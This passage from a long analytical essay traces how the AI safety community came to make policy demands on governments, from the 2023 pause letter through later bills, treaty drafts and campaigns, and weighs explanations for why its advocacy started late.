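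Altman agreed that developers should be more careful as their systems became more capable, but said in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues who had written an earlier paper with them on the risks of language models rejected the letter's premise. They thought it dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Ahmed told Overthink that Gebru also considered such demands a kind of advertising, because people who insist that AI is too powerful to continue help spread the companies' claims about it.

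Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such fears were greatly exaggerated and did not sign. The statement is the best public evidence that the heads of three leading laboratories shared the community's central fear, but it doesn't show that they agreed on a policy, because it called for no specific government action.

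People who disagreed about pausing work on AI mostly agreed about inspecting AI systems. In a survey from the same spring, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked specialists at AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations for their views on 50 possible safety practices for companies building AGI, and 51 replied. About 98 percent agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a system, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it, and have teams try to break its safeguards. These were practices for companies, and the researchers had chosen whom to ask.

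In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and other prominent scientists turned such practices into requests to governments in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked states to give auditors access to advanced systems, require companies to report incidents, and be ready to license or halt development if dangerous abilities appeared. They also wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, compared with FLI's figure of 5 percent in 2016. Several of these requests were specific enough to check once a government took them up.

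Together, these texts make 2023 the most defensible date for a common agenda. That agenda centred on inspecting powerful systems and giving public authorities enough power to act on the results. One wing demanded a halt to development. Ahmed similarly told Overthink that the community was "very divided" on regulation. He said some members wanted governments to watch who was buying huge amounts of computing power, others wanted to stop everything until there were proper safeguards, and AI companies preferred to regulate themselves. The mistakes that participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* attributed to the movement included its past neglect of policy and its support for a pause they considered unhelpful.

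### Demands since 2024

The first serious test of the common ground was SB 1047, a bill that the California senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal, and Google and Meta opposed it too. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

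In January 2024 MIRI made policy its first priority, communications its second and research its third, because it no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. Its policy goal was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. Late in 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other states in banning any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Owners of clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips would have to put them in monitored facilities. An inspector could check both limits, so the draft is far more precise than anything MIRI told the White House in 2016. Many safety researchers work for companies that would have to stop their main business under such a treaty. One of these companies, Anthropic, had argued that people need access to the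 most advanced models to learn how to make them safe.

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, asked for less and sought support from legislators. From late 2024 its staff briefed British parliamentarians one at a time. In its campaign statement, the group asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had endorsed the statement by December 2025. This is a demand for a particular government to take a particular action, though a fairly weak law would satisfy it. Ministers had put off their AI bill, reportedly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

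In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, since it names no government and does not say how anyone would measure consensus or public support. The 2023 letter demanded much less, and nobody complied with it, but compliance was easier to check.

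Street protests have not made the demands more exact. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at one called Stop the AI Race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says such protests focus on "hedged demands" about what chief executives should do. It argues that a technical community raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action.

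Other members of the community have sought influence through government appointments. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the issue with Ahmed's paper, says in Hendrix that non-profit groups linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He is a critic and gives no source for the figure. Haas describes posts like these as the route to lasting influence, but fellows who share an outlook may still disagree about a bill.

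On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Trump rejected guardrails and said that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president.

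Embedded evaluators are a stronger form of the outside audits that almost everyone in Schuett's survey had supported three years earlier, so this part of the agenda has lasted. The pledges are still promises that companies can withdraw, and keeping them requires no action by a public body. Coordination on speed and cooperation between countries would need governments, at least to enforce them against a company that refused. The people who share the fear of extinction have yet to agree on a text about these measures.

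### The order of the four features

The table gives the dates at which several organisations or factions shared each feature, so it leaves out Hibbard's draft of 2003.

| Feature | Shared from about | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2001 to 2008 | How far newcomers accept them |
| Causal beliefs | 2008 to 2014 | Speed of takeoff, and which policies would help |
| Standards of validity | 2009, in a thin form | Whether proofs, experiments or forecasts should decide |
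| Policy enterprise, strong reading | 2023 | Whether to halt development |

On these dates, the policy enterprise was the last of the four to become common, by about nine years. But it could begin before the others were complete, because people who disagreed about what counts as evidence, and about whether a pause would help, could still agree that outsiders should examine powerful systems. Inspection is attractive in this situation because it may produce some of the evidence they lack. If standards of validity count only once they are fully settled, then those standards come last, because they are still unsettled.

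Besides the four features, Haas requires members of an epistemic community to have recognised expertise, and that recognition also came late. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment and the people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Bostrom's book, the 2015 letter on research priorities and the arrival of Hinton and Bengio helped to change that. Before about 2015, the community had experts whom its own members recognised, but few whom a minister's scientific adviser would have thought to consult. Whatever its members thought about policy, it is doubtful that the community then fully met Haas's definition.

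On the weak reading, which requires only a common professional practice, the policy enterprise began early. SIAI had a research programme on Friendly AI from 2000, and FHI was studying existential risks from 2005. By 2008 people from both were writing for the same book, and in November 2012 MIRI held the first of its workshops on the mathematics of safe AI. This reading dates the policy enterprise to between 2008 and 2012, about the same time as the causal beliefs and the thin standards of validity, and more than a decade before the pause letter. The refusal to lobby would then not have been a gap, since the research was itself the policy enterprise.

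## Why the policy agenda came late

By about 2014 the AI risk community shared an account of why advanced AI could be catastrophic, but it took nine more years to agree on demands to governments. Members have since offered many reasons for the delay, most of them plausible. Each reason also implies something about when advocacy would begin and who would begin it, which can be checked against the dates. The reasons may have changed over time, and SIAI's for not lobbying in 2003 may have had little to do with Open Philanthropy's for not funding lobbyists in 2018.

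### Did other experts wait for settled science?

The policy agenda appeared even though the community never came to know which policies would help. Its late arrival therefore can't be explained by the common view that people have to understand a danger before they can recommend a remedy. By 2021 Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance and had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues. He reported that they agreed on very little, perhaps less than a few years before, and were divided even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. *Components of strategic clarity* describes "pervasive uncertainty", even about the goals of policy. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) suggests that this lack of clarity was holding the field back. The survey, run in October and November 2022, asked 229 knowledgeable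 people about 53 goals that funders might support, and 107 replied. FLI published its pause letter about four months later, without waiting for the field to become clearer.

Governments also began to act on ozone before the science was certain. The United States restricted spray cans in 1978 and the European Community adopted its first measure in 1980, years before British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. According to the notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, *Nature* ran an article called "The Great Ozone Controversy" in September 1987, the month in which governments agreed on the treaty. McElroy told the Senate the following month that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible for the change over Antarctica. The demands grew with the evidence. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for a total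 ban in September 1988, and 93 countries agreed to one in June 1990.

The experts on nuclear arms control are a closer parallel, because they too feared an event that had never happened. Adler writes that leaders had no nuclear war to study, so they based their expectations on the experts' causal theories and abstract models. The physicist Leo Szilard had called for step-by-step force reductions about a decade before such ideas became prominent. In 1960 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published an issue titled *Arms Control*. Jerome Wiesner, who wrote its foreword, became President Kennedy's science adviser the following year.

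*Adler* (2008), a blogger's reading notes on the article, quotes a list of these experts' detailed contributions to the negotiations that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They helped to work out the American bargaining positions, proposed ways to verify compliance, and suggested reviews after the treaty took effect and conditions under which a country could withdraw. The reviews and withdrawal terms partially answer Flynn's 2017 worry that early mistakes in AI policy would be hard to undo. Arms controllers had the same worry about a far more dangerous subject, and they included ways to correct mistakes in their proposals.

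Neither comparison is entirely fair to the AI risk community. Ozone scientists could measure the gas they were worried about, and the arms controllers' own government already had the weapons and wanted advice on them. In 2005, people who feared superintelligence could not point to an existing system, and no official wanted their advice. Haas and Adler also chose cases in which experts had influence, so a group that waited too long would be unlikely to appear in their special issue. But the two cases do show that experts can make specific proposals while the science is disputed, so the lack of settled science did not force AI researchers to wait, though they may have given it as a reason.

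### Takeoff speed and distrust of officials

The belief in a hard takeoff fits the quarrel of 2003 quite well, because Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about speed as well as regulation. But if this belief was what kept people from making demands, they should have started making them only after they gave it up. Yudkowsky still held it when he demanded a worldwide halt in 2023, and he made that demand because he had lost hope in technical research.

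The belief also explains little about the advice that FHI and MIRI gave the White House in 2016, because someone who expected decades of gradual progress could have given the same reasons for not regulating.

Distrust of government has a similar history. Yudkowsky stated it in 2001 and 2003, and people were still saying in 2022 that regulators did not understand advanced AI and so could not regulate it well. Distrust probably did not cause the delay, since there is little sign that members came to trust officials more before they made demands. It seems to have affected what they asked for more than whether they asked. Someone who thinks that officials can count chips but can't judge a design has a reason to prefer a ban to an inspectorate. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal fits this reasoning, since its enforcers would need to know how much computing power a company was using but hardly anything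 about Friendly AI.

### Keeping quiet about AI

Some people, including one who wrote a LessWrong post on arms races, were cautious because they feared what governments would do with the information. Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran an advocacy group in Washington, recalled a related worry that a government that understood the power of AI might take over the industry.

This fear should have weakened once governments noticed AI without the community's help, which happened by 2017, the year of China's national AI strategy. Yet Flynn reported a consensus for waiting that year, and the common demands came about six years later. Bostrom's book and FHI's briefings for foreign ministries also show that the community was not very secretive before 2017. Secrecy may explain why some people avoided the subject of arms races, but it can't explain most of the delay.

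After 2017, people worried less about starting a race than about losing one if the most careful country or company slowed down and others did not. This was one of the main objections Katja Grace heard when she asked why her colleagues did not try to slow AI down.

### Grace's list

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the fullest account of the reasons that members gave one another. She published it on 22 December, after many months of conversations. By slowing down she meant reducing the speed of AI research in general, moving effort from dangerous work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until people could be confident that it was safe. A government could bring about any of these, but so could researchers, funders and companies. She thought the community had dismissed the whole group of options without much thought, and she had heard many reasons for doing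 so:

- The United States would fall behind less careful countries, and careful companies would fall behind reckless ones.
- Coordinating the whole world is too hard, and nobody could convince even AI professors of the danger, let alone the public.
- People who work on AI capabilities are friends of the safety community, and to campaign for slower progress would be to betray them.
- Delay would buy only a few years, or else it would never end and humanity would lose the benefits of AI for good.
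- Fast progress now may be smoother and safer, and safety research may work best shortly before dangerous systems arrive.
- Safety-minded people learn useful skills in capabilities research and can influence the companies they work for.
- Advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it adds.
- Regulators are ignorant of advanced AI and would write the wrong rules.

She also suspected motives that people were less willing to defend. Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others loved the intellectual project, disliked conflict, or did not want to side with the Luddites. People associated the phrase "slowing down AI" with sabotage or terrorism, though it could just as well mean asking laboratories to agree on when to pause. She noticed that people tended to treat any partial measure as worthless, even a regulation that would stop most dangerous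 projects.

Grace agreed with another writer, who posts as lc, that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She did not think this was a full explanation, because the taboo itself needed explaining. She guessed that people saw slowing AI down as uncooperative and associated it with antisocial tactics. She was most struck by a double standard. By her account, the community had spent about fifteen years trying to build a perfectly good superintelligence, had found it very hard, and had then rejected the alternative of coordinating with other people as too ambitious.

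### Her replies

Grace argued that restraint in developing technology is common. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided cloning humans, without a treaty between them. Coordination doesn't always need an agreement. For example, almost nobody eats sand, simply because few people want to. If building a certain kind of AI would kill its builders, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop most of them.

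Her reply about races relies on three simple two-player games, in which each player either builds the technology or holds back. A player who builds loses 1 unit. In the first game, an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In the second, everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds. In the third, that disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening, and if it doesn't, the ordinary arms race follows. The table gives the average result for one player.

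| What the players do | Arms race | Certain disaster | 50 percent chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building whatever the rival does, but if disaster is certain, a player does better by holding back. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, the best choice is to copy the rival. When the rival builds, a player gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. When the rival holds back, a player gets −1 by building and 0 by holding back. With the same underlying payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent.

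Grace warned that the numbers were made up and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. If disaster means a loss of 1,000 units, the lower limit falls from 45 percent to less than 1 percent, but the upper limit stays at 90 percent, because a player who holds back suffers the same disaster if the rival builds. So over nearly the whole range, each side would hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. Two governments in that position have good reason to want a treaty with inspections. The fear of losing a race is then a reason to ask states to negotiate, though many people in the community took it as a reason to ask for nothing.

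She also made a more complicated model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of any safety work also benefits the rival. In one example, AI carried only a 7 percent risk of doom and the rival put everything into speed. The best response in the model was to put everything into safety, though most people would probably expect racing to be better. She did not trust the model very far. Her point was that whether to race depends on the details, and people had been treating the answer as obvious.

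She answered the claim that regulators are too ignorant by arguing that slowing things down takes very little understanding, and that ignorant regulators do it every day without meaning to. This is a fair answer for someone who wants less AI research of every kind, but it doesn't help someone who wants a law that stops careless projects and lets careful ones continue. A year's delay gives everyone working on the problem another year, and politics and public opinion can change a great deal in that time. She left the arguments for fast progress open because she knew of no decisive analysis on either side.

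Grace wrote that she had seen the community only through "a one-person window" and that things might be different in Washington. They were somewhat different, as Flynn and Khan had argued there two years earlier for restricting exports of chip-making equipment, which would slow AI down at least in China. Her essay is good evidence that people around her avoided the subject of slowing AI down in 2022, but weaker evidence about 2005 or 2015. Someone could also reject slowing AI down and still want audits or licences.

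### Friends in the laboratories

Advocates who did not want to offend AI researchers would start with requests that most researchers liked, and leave those that threatened researchers' work until enough researchers shared the fear. The record fits this closely. In 2015 and 2016, the community asked for research money and a ban on certain weapons. In 2017, it agreed on principles that the heads of laboratories were happy to sign. In 2023, it asked for restraint on AI development itself, and Hinton and Bengio were among those asking.

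People also gave this reason at the time. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who thought that trying to slow research through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She also reports that Yudkowsky had worried about alienating the leading laboratories. Grace replies that many AI researchers were afraid too. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. She adds that even if the safety community could not risk making such demands, plenty of other people could.

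This explanation fits the years after 2015 better than the earlier ones. In 2003, SIAI had few friends among mainstream AI researchers to lose, and its leaders had no reputation for tact. The early requests were also easier to make for other reasons. For example, the weapons ban had experienced campaigners behind it. The order of events also does not show whether people kept quiet to preserve friendships, to keep their jobs at AI companies, or because working alongside developers had convinced them that the developers were careful.

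### Nobody had a good proposal

The claim that nobody had a proposal is literally false, as Hibbard's 2003 draft shows. It is more defensible to say that nobody had a proposal that specialists thought would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser's change of mind supports this. In 2021 he saw almost no consensus on what to aim for, but in 2023 he wrote that much had changed and listed policies he tentatively thought would help.

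AI had also become easier to regulate. By 2023 the most capable systems came from a few companies, which each trained them on many thousands of specialised chips. A government could set a threshold for computing power, find the companies that exceeded it, and require tests of the finished model. The demands of 2023, which referred to GPT-4, audits and large collections of chips, relied on these features. Such measures would have been little use against the lone programmer in a basement whom Yudkowsky had imagined in 2001.

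However, the lack of proposals may have been a result of the research-only strategy as well as a cause of the delay. Arms controllers worked out their proposals while advising officials, who could tell them what was unworkable. Very few people concerned about superintelligence did such work before CSET opened in 2019. Altman's 2015 blog post had already suggested inspecting what companies' systems could do, so the basic idea did not depend on GPT-4, and someone could have spent the next eight years working out the details.

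### When governments asked

Haas argues that networks of experts emerge and grow in response to demand for their advice. On this account, the AI risk community had no advice for governments because no government was asking for it, and this should have changed as AI visibly improved after 2012.

When the White House invited comments in 2016, FHI and MIRI had a clear opportunity to make demands, but they chose to recommend research and advise against regulation. Their responses are strong evidence against the explanation that advocates made no demands because governments had not asked.

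Later, by contrast, advocates kept making demands as official interest declined. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes that decline, which followed Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Paris meeting in early 2025 was nominally part of the same series, but its hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. FLI still called for a ban on superintelligence that October, and MIRI's governance team published its draft treaty soon afterwards. This shows only that a community that already has an agenda can keep making demands without an invitation. The evidence from 2016 is more telling, because it shows that an invitation was not enough to produce demands.

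### The preference for research

A simpler explanation is that the community consisted of people who liked research and funded more of it. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington, made this case in a seven-post series in 2025, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time equivalents doing research and 55.75 doing advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He counted people from public websites and LinkedIn profiles, classified them mainly by job title, and split managers' time between the two kinds of work.

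He did not publish the list of names, so others cannot easily check his judgements, but those judgements would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. He left out the ten people at his own organisation. Counting them all as advocates reduces the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI, and adding them to the original figures raises the ratio to about 4. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy, the ratio was still nearly three to one.

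Green-Lowe thought the ratio should be the other way round. If a thousand people are building houses, it makes sense for one of them to work full-time as a surveyor. If only two people are building, it does not, however good the surveying is. In the same way, he argued, research on AI governance does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when there are hardly any advocates. He ranked activities by their distance from changing what AI companies have an incentive to do:

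- Governments act directly, by passing and enforcing laws.
- Advocates are one step away.
- People who draft bills for the advocates are two steps away.
- People who comment on other people's proposals are three steps away.
- People who study general questions are four steps away, and he thought most of the field's research was of this kind.

His experience in Congress made him impatient with further study. In December 2024 he met staff from at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists that year, most of whom worked on other subjects.

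One reader replied that good research can be the best form of advocacy, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that took a great deal of research and reached Vance. The reader added that research also wins over people like Bengio, and that one such person may have more influence than many full-time advocates. Green-Lowe answered that *AI 2027* was itself an advocacy document, with a vivid story at the front and the research on secondary pages. He agreed that the first famous scientist to support a cause can transform it, but thought the tenth mostly just adds to the count. Another commenter doubted that Vance's reading of the scenario had changed any government decision, and thought the *AI 2027* team would now achieve more by meeting policymakers than by doing further research.

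These replies did not address a weakness in the comparison with house-building, which is that builders already know how a house should be built. If nobody knows whether a policy makes the world safer, more advocates could do more harm, and research that settles the question is very valuable even to a small campaign. Green-Lowe answered that some policies are clearly better than nothing. He wanted developers of billion-dollar models to need a second opinion before release, for example from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator. His answer is convincing for modest measures like this, but less so for a worldwide halt.

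He blamed the imbalance partly on the main funders, who in his view employed mostly academic researchers and judged applications too informally. He had an interest in this, since the first of the seven posts was an appeal for money for his own organisation, which most of these funders had refused to support. The organisation soon closed, and *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* gives several reasons, including hiring mistakes and funders' bias towards research. A later post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, repeats the figure of 3.6 without independently confirming it, and adds that the field gives more status to research and that many organisations censor themselves.

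The early history gives some support to the explanation about funders. FLI got its first large gift from Musk, and it organised both the weapons letter of 2015 and the pause letter of 2023. FHI, MIRI and the research groups that relied on Open Philanthropy were slower to make demands. But FLI's founders may have been more willing to campaign, and like-minded donors may have chosen them for that reason.

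The preference for research can't explain why the community began making demands of governments when it did, because the preference continued afterward. A community can agree on what it wants from governments and still employ very few people to ask for it, and two years after the pause letter, researchers still greatly outnumbered advocates.

### What changed in 2022

In 2023 a LessWrong reader asked why the AI alignment community had not prepared for the sudden public interest in AI, and several people who had worked in the field for years tried to answer. Their recollections in the thread, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, are useful, though they come from people who chose to reply and knew how events had turned out. One of them warned that the question relied on hindsight, because the community might have prepared for many other futures that never came.

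One person wrote that the community had been tiny and that voters had cared far more about health care and the economy. It was also unclear in advance what to ask for, so any plan would have gone out of date every few years. A researcher at an industry laboratory had expected the community's requests to become stronger gradually, as more people accepted the danger. The speed of the change surprised this researcher, who with more warning would have wanted some "huge asks" ready. Another person blamed the movement's culture, saying that it had many thinkers and few people who got things done, and that the thinkers sometimes discouraged outreach to the public.

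The reader who had asked the question suggested that people might have thought public persuasion pointless because they expected a hard takeoff. The person who replied said only that it was hard to generalise about a community with so many different views. Someone else rejected the premise. AI risk had become a respectable concern, with sympathetic newspaper articles and British government money for safety research, and this person credited twenty years of groundwork. If that is right, the years of research prepared advocates to make demands, and only those who wanted a strict international treaty had reason to think the community had failed.

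At least three prominent people had moved away from the old strategy, or were questioning it, before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and the public took notice. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in the thread that he had begun to do much less technical work and more outreach earlier that year. He expected AI to threaten Google's search business in 2023, and at a party he had met well-connected people who were becoming much more anxious about AI. Grace's conversations began months before her essay. Yudkowsky had announced in April 2022 that he no longer expected humanity to survive.

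AI risk advocates were reacting to the same progress in AI that the public saw later, which makes the remaining explanations hard to separate. Within about eighteen months, better systems made technical researchers less hopeful that they would finish their work in time, brought eminent AI scientists over to the advocates' side, gave regulators large and visible targets, and put the subject on front pages. Each of these changes could have led people to make demands, and each probably made the others more likely. If Hinton and Bengio had spoken out in 2019, when few voters had heard of large language models, we could compare the effect of their support with the effect of public attention. But both arrived in the same few months, so the dates alone can't show which mattered more.
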